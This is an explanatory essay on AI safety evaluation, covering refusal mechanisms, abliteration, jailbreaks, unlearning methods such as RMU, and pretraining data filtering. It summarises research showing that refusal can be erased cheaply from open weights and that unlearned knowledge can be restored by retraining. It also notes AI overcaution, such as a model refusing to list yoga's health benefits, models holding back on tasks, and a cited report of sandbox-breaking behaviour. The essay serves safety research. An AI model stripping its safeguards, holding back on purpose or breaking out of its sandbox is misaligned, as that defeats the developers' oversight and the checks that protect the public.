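Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights, reports cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and divides progress towards a working attack into 16 markers. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.44 markers in a single attempt, and 10.75 when the test software urged it to continue after it stopped early. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

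In Harding and Sharadin's terms, Anthropic removed an external mask and left the model unchanged, so the results also apply directly to Fable 5's weights. For much of its work on biological and chemical weapons, however, the company used an earlier helpful-only version. Under Harding and Sharadin's convention, this is a different model, so its results apply to the released model only if harmlessness training left the relevant capabilities intact. Anthropic expected these capabilities to be broadly similar in the two versions but did not compare them directly. This assumption is plausible because such training seems to have little effect on what a model can do, but a direct comparison would have been better.

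Even the helpful-only version considered refusing or holding back on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. Anthropic saw no sign that this made the model's work materially worse, and judged that it did not significantly affect the overall conclusions. But a test with safeguards off can underestimate what a model can do if the model still holds back.

Helpful-only testing can also show that a model is less capable of a task than its refusal might suggest. The fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to take part in covert influence campaigns, and Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run one by itself. Developers need to repeat such tests for each new model. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic tested in September, was better at planning and running these campaigns than Opus 5 had been.

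Some tests remove only the outer safeguards to measure how often the model itself refuses. Anthropic gave its models 61 prohibited cyber requests, such as requests to write malware, and ran each one ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 81.0 per cent. These rates are close even though Opus 5.5 is much more capable on most tests, so they would be a poor guide to what either model could do if it complied.

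Safeguards can also distort comparisons between models. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and tested it on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. With the safeguards on, the gap would have partly reflected how strict Opus 5.5's filters are.

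### What a user can do with the model

Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do by using it, and either can exceed the other. Inexperienced programmers might be able to write malware with help from a model that could not write it on its own. Conversely, Fable 5's weights are capable of cyber work that its customers cannot normally get from it.

How much a user gets from a model also depends on the user. In its tests on chemical weapons, Anthropic found that the model helped people more if they had more scientific expertise, although non-experts also did better with it than with the internet alone. The company says that getting the best scientific work from its models usually takes knowledge of the science, skill with language models and, often, repeated attempts. A test run by experts may therefore show what a model can do but not what a beginner could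 get from it.

Sometimes a model seems to make up for missing expertise. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a specialist in using language models and gave the pairs 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all three expert teams. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model cancelled out the experts' advantage. That may be right, but there were only six teams, and none worked without the model. Every biologist also had a skilled partner, so the exercise is weak evidence of what a biologist would achieve without one.

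Access also matters, and a developer cannot fully control it by vetting customers. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

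## How refusal is produced and what remains without it

Someone who has a model's weights can usually stop it from refusing, and the model often does about as well on ordinary tests afterwards. This suggests that refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. The strength of this evidence depends on what refusal training changes inside the model and on whether the model gives good answers to the requests it used to refuse.

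### From a harmful request to a declining answer

A language model represents each token of a request as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. The layers combine information from different tokens, so by the end of the request the numbers reflect what the whole request is about. The model then uses them to choose each token of its reply.

Pretraining data includes plenty of text about fraud and weapons, so a pretrained model's internal activity probably already differs between harmful and harmless requests. Refusal training uses this difference by teaching the model to start a refusal when its activity indicates a harmful request. The start matters most, because a reply that begins with an apology usually goes on to decline. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) cites earlier work showing that safety training acts mainly on the first few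 tokens of the reply.

This process does not have to remove the model's knowledge of how fraud works, but it could still remove some of it, so researchers have to check.

### One direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one *direction* that largely controls refusal. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across the list of numbers a model computes as it processes text, much as "north-east" is a fixed pattern of change in latitude and longitude.

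The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Erasing the direction made them refuse far fewer and produce unsafe content. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues measured refusal by looking for typical phrases such as apologies. A model could avoid those phrases and still write nonsense, so they also had a separate model judge whether each reply was unsafe. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, three Qwen models complied with 7 to 9.5 per cent before the direction was erased and 78 to 84 per cent afterwards. With the direction erased, three Llama 2 models complied with 61 to 80 per cent when they ran without their developer's default instructions, which include safety guidelines, but only 4 to 23 per cent when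 they ran with them. The instructions could therefore still lead these models to refuse after the direction was erased.

General ability hardly changed. In the largest model of each family, scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and by between −0.7 and +1.5 points on a test of school mathematics. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports a similar check on six newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, in which MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points.

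Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to remove refusal from a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than $5. Recovering what refusal training blocks can therefore cost almost nothing for anyone who has the weights. The researchers add that their findings may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

Later work has revised the claim that there is a single refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched three model families (Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3) and found "cones" of directions in which every direction affects refusal. These cones had up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and larger models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

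The directions in a cone might all be versions of one mechanism. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one also weakened the other. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if erasing either one leaves the other just as strong in every layer. Several directions came close to passing. In one small model, erasing several of these together reduced refusal more than erasing only one, which suggests that they contribute to refusal in different ways.

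Both findings can be right, since disrupting one mechanism may stop most refusals even if others contribute. A tester who switches off only one mechanism may therefore still not see everything the model can do.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues could not say what their direction represents, which might be refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger" that leads to refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

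At the end of the user's request, the models' internal activity mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. Slightly later, just before the reply, it mainly reflected whether the model was going to refuse. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activity still looked like that for other harmless requests at the first point, but like that for refused requests at the second. Harmful requests that the model accepted mostly showed the reverse pattern.

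To check that the signals had different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". A stronger sense of harm should produce "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should produce "No". The models began to switch to "Certainly" when the researchers strengthened the harm signal, but generally kept answering "No" when the researchers strengthened the refusal signal.

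Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to accept harmful requests, using up to 400 examples. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm signal barely changed. The training seems to have left the models' recognition of harm intact but broken its link to refusal.

However, models do not reliably recognise harmful requests. When Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal as a filter, it caught 94 per cent of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59 per cent of those accepted by Llama 3 and 55 per cent of those accepted by Qwen 2. Some harmful requests probably get through because the model does not recognise them as harmful.

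Refusal can also depend on cues that have little to do with what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues took 130 requests that eight models had all answered. Adding one unrelated word with harmful associations raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. For harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, replacing one word with a synonym cut refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a word with little influence changed them by at most 2 points.

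A refusal rate therefore depends partly on the words used in the test. Two equally dangerous sets of requests could give quite different rates, so a low rate on one set is weak evidence of what the model knows or how well its safeguards work.

### What a model knows while it refuses

The strongest evidence that models still have the knowledge they refuse to share comes from unaltered models. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, made an open-ended version of WMDP's multiple-choice questions by removing the answer options. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each open-ended question ten times, then compared its refusals with its multiple-choice answers.

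The model almost never refused multiple-choice questions, even those it usually refused in open-ended form. Its accuracy on those questions was about the same as on questions it never refused. The weights did not change between the two tests, so the model could not have learned the answers in between.

Epifantsev and colleagues found that the model's tendency to refuse an open question built up gradually over many layers. With a multiple-choice question, the model settled on a letter within a few middle layers and the refusal never formed. Disabling some of the components that choose the letter raised the probability of starting a refusal from under 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. This small effect is some evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing. The results for a second model, Qwen3-8B, were weaker, partly because it refused much less often.

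A model that does well on the multiple-choice version might still answer the open question poorly if it stopped refusing, because picking the right answer from four is easier than producing it.

### Compliance and competence

If a model stops refusing and its benchmark scores hold, it probably had the capability already. Erasing the refusal direction adds no facts about biology or computer security, so any such knowledge the model then shows must come from its earlier training. Erasure therefore gives better evidence of existing capability than fine-tuning on examples that might contain the answers.

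MMLU consists mostly of questions that models answer even with refusal intact, so a stable score shows that the model is undamaged, not that it can do what it used to refuse. The judge that Arditi and colleagues used detects unsafe content but does not check whether the content is correct. A model needs no expertise to write a defamatory article, but its instructions for a difficult experiment can count as unsafe and still not work.

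In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured compliance and competence separately. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting a model past its refusals. Judging whether a jailbroken model's dangerous answers are correct takes rare expertise, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some models not to answer questions on a subject such as biology or mathematics, and fine-tuned others to refuse such questions.

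Researchers used a model's existing safety training to produce refusals by rewriting ordinary arithmetic problems to be about bombs. To make sure the odd wording didn't make the problems harder, they kept a problem only if the model could solve a version about something harmless, such as unicorns.

They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the answers with the original model's accuracy. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of accuracy that is lost, counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered:

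Jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

If a model normally solves 80 per cent of the problems but gets only 20 per cent of its answers right after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax, or the proportion of accuracy lost, is 75 per cent. Nikolić and colleagues found taxes of up to 92 per cent on mathematics, though some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. Jailbreaks that were about equally likely to get an answer sometimes differed greatly in how often the answer was right.

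The jailbreaks with low taxes recovered nearly all of the model's mathematical ability, so training it to refuse mathematics had not destroyed that ability. The high taxes must therefore come from the jailbreaks themselves. This means a good answer from a jailbroken model is strong evidence that it has a capability, but a bad answer is weak evidence that it lacks one.

However, the researchers added most of these refusals quickly, to models that had already finished training. A developer's own safety training is longer and might do more damage. The near-constant MMLU scores in other studies suggest that it does little damage, at least to general knowledge.

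### OpenAI's worst-case study

A developer releasing an open-weight model has to consider that others may stop it from refusing and may also try to make it more capable. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, examined both possibilities for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release. They made one version that no longer refused, and others trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computation but could not build such a model from scratch.

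The modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. Removing refusal did not noticeably reduce its general ability.

One biology test shows why the two kinds of version need separate results. Its questions require long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20 per cent. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, so its score doesn't measure what it knew. The version trained for biology scored higher than the experts, but that score overstates the released model's knowledge because the trained version had received extra training in biology and in using a web browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing.

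After biology training, the model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model from the same year, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest.

The original model never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training it on 264 hacking puzzles improved its results on professional-level puzzles only slightly, and the difference was within the margin of error. Without hints, every version failed every attack on a simulated network. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. The original cybersecurity scores were therefore a fair measure of the model's ability, whereas in biology a refusal had hidden it.

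OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in either field. This finding contributed to the decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full potential, because their training sets were small and their tools simple. They think further pretraining on biology texts could have added more capability than their methods did. Their conclusion also applies to only one model, from August 2025. The open-weight models that AISI later tested on its simulated networks were considerably more capable, and the same exercise could produce a different result with them.

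### What else changes when refusal goes

Refusal is not easy to detach, because removing it can change other behavior. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tried to remove refusal from one subject at a time in two models with about 7 billion parameters, then measured refusals in seven areas.

Removing refusals about cybersecurity had fairly limited effects on other categories. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell from 67 to 6 per cent in cybersecurity and from 94 to 64 per cent in a category called "safety", but hardly changed for bias. Removing refusals in the safety category affected other categories much more, lowering the same model's refusal rate from 67 to 10 per cent for cybersecurity and from 96.5 to 39.5 per cent for bias. The pattern was similar in the second model, Qwen-7B.

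Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the safety intervention while also training the models on examples of refusals from the other areas. This prevented only some of the spread. Mistral's refusal rate for bias fell to 56.5 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent without the added examples, and was still well below its starting level.

Mushtaq and colleagues found that weakened refusal spreads more between subjects that the model represents in similar ways. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal differs between kinds of harm, while the refusal signal is much the same for all of them. This may explain the spread, because if many subjects share one way of refusing, weakening it for one will tend to weaken it for others.

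This evidence counts against the view that refusal has a separate mechanism for each subject. It does not show that refusal is linked to knowledge. MMLU scores fell only slightly after the safety intervention, from 59.1 to 58.0 for Mistral and from 71.7 to 71.5 for Qwen. But Mushtaq and colleagues chose when to stop training partly by checking that performance on a sample of MMLU subjects had not fallen much, so the stable scores partly reflect that choice.

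Other side effects are harder to see in such scores. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues found that removing refusal consistently lowered TruthfulQA scores, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. They point out that many of the test's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the loss by about 40 per cent on average by choosing the direction more precisely, so some of the loss came from the method rather than from the absence of refusal.

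Removing refusal may also change a model's judgement. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares models from two families with versions altered to no longer refuse, across 21,600 decisions. In both families, the altered versions made more optimistic decisions, gave longer justifications and used fewer words that express uncertainty. Worse instruction-following did not explain these changes. Stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, so some side effects vary between model families.

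These shifts matter to a developer who uses a non-refusing version to test what the released model can do. The two versions will probably score about the same on a factual test. But on a long task that requires the model to detect its own mistakes, a version that is more optimistic and less likely to express doubt could do worse than the original would if it did not refuse, or could continue where the original would have stopped.

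## Trying to remove a capability after training

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so some researchers have tried to remove the knowledge through *unlearning*. They start with a trained model and two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples of what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep. Unlearning succeeds if the new model does badly on the subject of the forget set and about as well as before on everything else.

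The idea of unlearning comes from privacy. If a customer asks a company to delete her records, the company may also want to undo their influence on a model it has already trained. The forget set is then exactly those records, and the ideal result is the model the company would have had without them. With hazardous knowledge, nobody has a list of every text that taught the model virology, so the forget set is only a sample and the method has to generalise from it. Li and colleagues therefore made their forget sets from biology papers and documents on the code-sharing site GitHub, without using the WMDP questions. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

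### Representation misdirection

The method that Li and colleagues introduced, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), acts on a model's internal activity rather than its answers. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and train another copy to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from what they want. The loss has two parts:

Forget loss = average of ‖new activity − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set

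Retain loss = average of ‖new activity − original activity‖² over the tokens of the retain set

Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

"Activity" here means the list of numbers that one layer computes for a token. The bars and the small 2 stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in two lists. The letter u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far along it the activity should go. The forget loss is therefore small when every token of a hazardous text produces the same large, meaningless activity. The retain loss is small when ordinary text produces the same activity as in the original model. The number α sets the balance between the two losses.

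If a layer's activity were just two numbers, the random target might be (6, 8). A token in a virology paper that produces (1, 2) has a forget loss of 5² + 6² = 61, and training will push its activity towards the target. If the same training shifts the activity for a token in an ordinary article from (3, 1) to (3.5, 1), the retain loss is 0.25. But with α at 100, this adds 25 to the total loss, so further training will tend to pull that activity back.

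Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing very large activity from an earlier one, which is why the model stops giving good answers on the hazardous subject. They changed the weights of only three layers. The scores they published in 2024, in per cent, were:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
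| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the models lost most of the knowledge they had shown on WMDP. They lost little of their general knowledge. Earlier methods did much worse. One left Zephyr-7B with 43.8 per cent in biology and cut its score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU cut the conversation score only to 7.10.

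The researchers had also collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing texts. Unlearning worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because training on texts close to the forget set could restore the knowledge being removed. But the Wikipedia articles did little to preserve knowledge of neighbouring subjects, which helps to explain why the model lost introductory virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods of this kind for disturbing a model's activity without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge, and proposes a more selective version.

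### What a low score can mean

A score close to chance has three possible explanations. The knowledge may be gone from the weights. It may still be there but unusable, because training has scrambled the activity that would turn it into an answer. Or it may be intact, but something like refusal steers the model away from the right answer whenever the subject comes up.

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read the right answer from the unlearned models' internal activity, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also tried an automated attack, using two questions, which quickly got answers from the original Yi-34B but only gibberish from the unlearned version, even after seven hours. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because knowledge can be in a model's weights without appearing in its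 activity. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes are not powerful enough to detect such knowledge.

Gibberish is also the expected result if RMU scrambles knowledge instead of deleting it. Li and colleagues concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes so few layers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU and its variants as randomising a model's internal representations. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random target with a direction associated with truthfulness, in two models with 7 billion parameters. Unlearning still worked, and the models also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. That improvement is easier to explain if the method redirects the models' internal activity than if it deletes knowledge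 about viruses.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) show in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that refusal could explain a low WMDP score, even though written refusals do not affect the score. They trained Zephyr-7B to prefer refusals to correct answers on WMDP's subjects, and its biology score fell from 64.4 to 27.9 per cent. The RMU version scored 29.9 per cent. Refusal training did more damage to general knowledge, and correct answers were easier to read from the refusal-trained model's internal activity. The two methods therefore probably work differently inside the model, but one could not tell this from the WMDP scores.

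### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A more direct test is to train the unlearned model further and see how much of the capability returns. Łucki and colleagues found that a very small amount of further training restored most of the biology score lost to RMU.

An obvious objection to such tests is that the further training may have taught the model the answers. Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to rule this out, starting from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has completely removed this fact, the weights should contain no trace of whether the model originally learned 1948 or 1949. In the notation of information theory:

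I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is the *mutual information*, or how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They took facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and divided them into five groups. After unlearning all five, they retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. A model cannot work out when the World Health Organization began from the dates of other events, so if accuracy on the fifth group rises well above guessing, the model must have kept the knowledge.

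They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy on that group after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method when the model had lost no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on other questions through unlearning. The facts tested included those in a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

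The measure slightly overstates recovery, because a model that had lost everything would still get about 25 per cent right by guessing. If the original model scores 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means the unlearned model scores about 53 per cent. After a correction for guessing, it has regained about 79 per cent of the original's knowledge.

Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain questions fell to the level of guessing, retraining still restored much of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. The need to preserve general ability was therefore not the only limit on the method.

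The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birthdays for invented people and then tried to make it forget them. Two of the methods kept the recovery rate below 35 per cent, but RMU did not. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent after training on some of them, which confirms that learning some birthdays helps little with guessing the others. A method that removes invented facts may do much worse on knowledge from pretraining.

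A high recovery rate on this test is more informative than a low one. When Deeb and Roger tried the test on a model they had deliberately trained to hide some birthdays and not others, retraining raised accuracy on the hidden ones from 35 to 83 per cent. But a low rate might only mean that a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some did nothing for the rest. The test also requires independent facts. Nobody can divide the ability to write code into five parts that don't help with one another, so the experiment doesn't show how well unlearning removes a skill.

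### Hidden, but not by refusal

If the knowledge survives unlearning, refusal might be hiding it. A small, informal experiment tested this on six versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each produced with a different unlearning method. The researcher looked in each version for a direction that controlled refusal, like the one in ordinary chat models, but only one version had a clean one. Switching it off cut that version's refusals of harmful requests from 98 per cent to zero. The version's WMDP biology score did not recover, and the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of more than 1.4 percentage points.

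In another test, the same version's score rose from about 34 to 58 per cent, compared with 73 per cent before unlearning. Unlearning therefore seems to have left much of the knowledge in this model without hiding it behind ordinary refusal. One version is too little evidence to generalise from, and the other five are poor evidence either way, since one already complied with most harmful requests and some wrote text too incoherent to judge.

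The experiment also suggests that scores can overstate recovery. The researcher read the model's explanations for a small sample of questions on which its answer had changed after an attempt to recover the knowledge. Only 40 to 47 per cent of the explanations properly supported the right answer. The figure was 60 to 63 per cent even for answers that had been right all along, so some of the faulty explanations came from damage that unlearning had already done. Łucki and colleagues likewise found that a model could regain most of its multiple-choice score while still being unable to hold a sensible conversation.

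### Unlearning knowledge and unlearning toxic language

Developers may want a model to unlearn habits as well as knowledge. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) argue that the two need different methods. They compared unlearning hazardous knowledge with unlearning toxic language in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

To remove knowledge, the researchers modified RMU so that its loss depends on the direction of the model's activations and ignores their size. They also let the training process adjust α, because the best value varied greatly between models. A similar method for toxic language reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent. They then found that the direction associated with toxicity changes from layer to layer, and designed a loss that acts on several layers at once, which reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 per cent.

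To compare methods on a scale from 0 to 1, Atil and colleagues multiply a score for forgetting by a score for general knowledge, after correcting for guessing. Their method for removing hazardous knowledge scored 0.43 on Mistral, compared with 0.40 for RMU, and 0.35 on Olmo, compared with 0.28 for RMU. On Llama it scored zero, which is what the formula gives when general knowledge falls to the level of guessing. The gains are modest, considering that the models scored between 0.27 and 0.30 before any unlearning.

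The comparison is still useful because it shows that success at unlearning one thing is weak evidence that unlearning another will succeed. Atil and colleagues did not test whether further training would reverse the effects, but they cite earlier work in which a common form of preference training made a model less toxic while leaving the patterns that produce toxic language largely intact. That may be good enough for ordinary users, who mostly want the model not to insult them, but it is less reassuring for hazardous knowledge, where the developer is worried about a person who will work to get the answer.

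### How durable is a safeguard?

Some researchers have tried to make unlearning withstand further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents a method in which a model first unlearns hazardous knowledge and is then trained to resist attempts to restore it. The paper reports that the method held up against a wide range of attacks and concludes that progress on protecting open-weight models is "tractable".

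Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested this method along with another called RepNoise, which pushes a model's activity on harmful questions towards random noise. They used only the kinds of attack that the original researchers had claimed their defences could withstand, and mostly the same software and data. When they repeated an attack several times, changing only the random order of the training examples, both defences failed in some runs. In two of the settings for RepNoise, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as it would be with no defence. The original results fell in a favourable part of the range that Qi and colleagues observed.

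Averaging an attack's results over several runs can make a model seem safer than it is. If an attack works one time in five, someone who tries it five times has about a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can keep the copy of the model on which it worked. Qi and colleagues found that small changes in the training software, or in the wording of the test questions, could also change the result.

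They compare the problem to certifying a safe. One standard rating means a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover an hour-long attack or the use of explosives. A claim that unlearning is durable needs similar limits, but these are harder to set for a model than for a safe because anyone with the weights can alter them in ways the developer never tested.

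### What a higher recovery cost is worth

Defenders of unlearning can accept most of these findings and still think it worthwhile. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for closed-weight models, whose users cannot retrain the weights directly. If a provider lets customers fine-tune a model through its online service, it can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before the customer uses the model. In that setting, scrambling knowledge may be nearly as safe as removing it, provided no wording of a request gets around the scrambling. Łucki and colleagues found wordings that partly did, so the protection is imperfect even for closed-weight models.

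Qi and colleagues also accept that the defences they broke may make attacks harder in some cases. Deeb and Roger add that making the information hard enough to reach could suffice for safety, even without removing it completely. They still prefer to aim for removal because developers have often overestimated how hard it was to get around their models' safeguards.

Removing a capability is more useful the harder the capability is to restore. RMU's removal seems easy to reverse once the weights are public, because a little further training restores most of the lost benchmark score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address relearning in open models.

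### Distilling an unlearned model

A newer approach uses *distillation*, in which developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) first shows that matching outputs is not enough to remove a capability. The researchers trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs on text in both languages were almost indistinguishable from those of the English-only model. It appeared to have forgotten Korean, but when the researchers trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did.

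They also trained a new network with random weights to match the same English-only outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The new network and the formerly bilingual model had nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, so the difference in learning speed must come from what the bilingual model had kept in its weights. An experiment with arithmetic, in which the models were supposed to lose multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

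Developers don't usually have a model that never learned the unwanted subject, so Lee and colleagues tried using a model that had been through unlearning as the teacher. A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs. If those outputs reveal nothing about Korean, the student cannot inherit any Korean left in the teacher's weights. With all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU, the student relearned the lost subject more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model whose training data had never included the subject.

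How well distillation works depends on the quality of the teacher model. In the arithmetic experiment, the model produced by RMU solved 62 per cent of the problems it was meant to keep solving and 6.8 per cent of those it was meant to stop solving. The best method's model solved 80 per cent and 1.3 per cent, respectively. Distilling the RMU model improved on RMU alone, but the resulting student was less resistant to relearning than students distilled from better teachers.

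Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation:

Damaged weights = (1 − a) × unlearned weights + a × b × random noise

Setting a to 0 leaves the weights unchanged, while setting both a and b to 1 leaves nothing of the old network. Values in between take less computation but give less protection. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning about as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. Lee and colleagues report that the method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

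These results are promising, but the clearest come from very small models and from subjects that are easy to separate. Korean is much easier to distinguish from English than hazardous virology is from the virology a vaccine designer needs. For the largest models, even 60 per cent of the cost of retraining would be a lot of money. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and applying unlearning to the large model first would add little to the cost.

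Distillation is closer to prevention than to removal, because the student never had the capability. It is expensive for much the same reason as prevention, because the developer has to train most or all of a network again.

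## Keeping a capability from forming

If removing a capability thoroughly means retraining much of a network, a developer may do better to keep the capability from forming. The developer can filter the pretraining data, or confine what the model learns about a hazardous subject to a part of the network that can be deleted later.

### Filtering out biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training language models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They built the filter in two stages to limit the compute needed to run it on hundreds of millions of documents.

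In the first stage, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist. The researchers had a language model compile this list from 24,453 biology papers that accompany WMDP. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The keyword search might flag both a health notice about coughs and a paper on how a pathogen spreads, but the classifier can let the notice through. Running both stages on all the data took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a model.

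The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged. It removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the main training phase of 500 billion tokens, and 9.36 per cent in a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional text. The "weak" filter added the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96 per cent of documents there. Models trained on filtered data saw some of the remaining text twice, so that every model had the same amount of training.

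The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so a filtered model could have nearly matched the unfiltered one without knowing any of the biology. The researchers therefore relied on two stricter subsets. The first has the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions, and the model never sees their options together. Instead, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer by itself, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

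The scores, in per cent, were:

| Training data | Biology, options together | Biology, options separate | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
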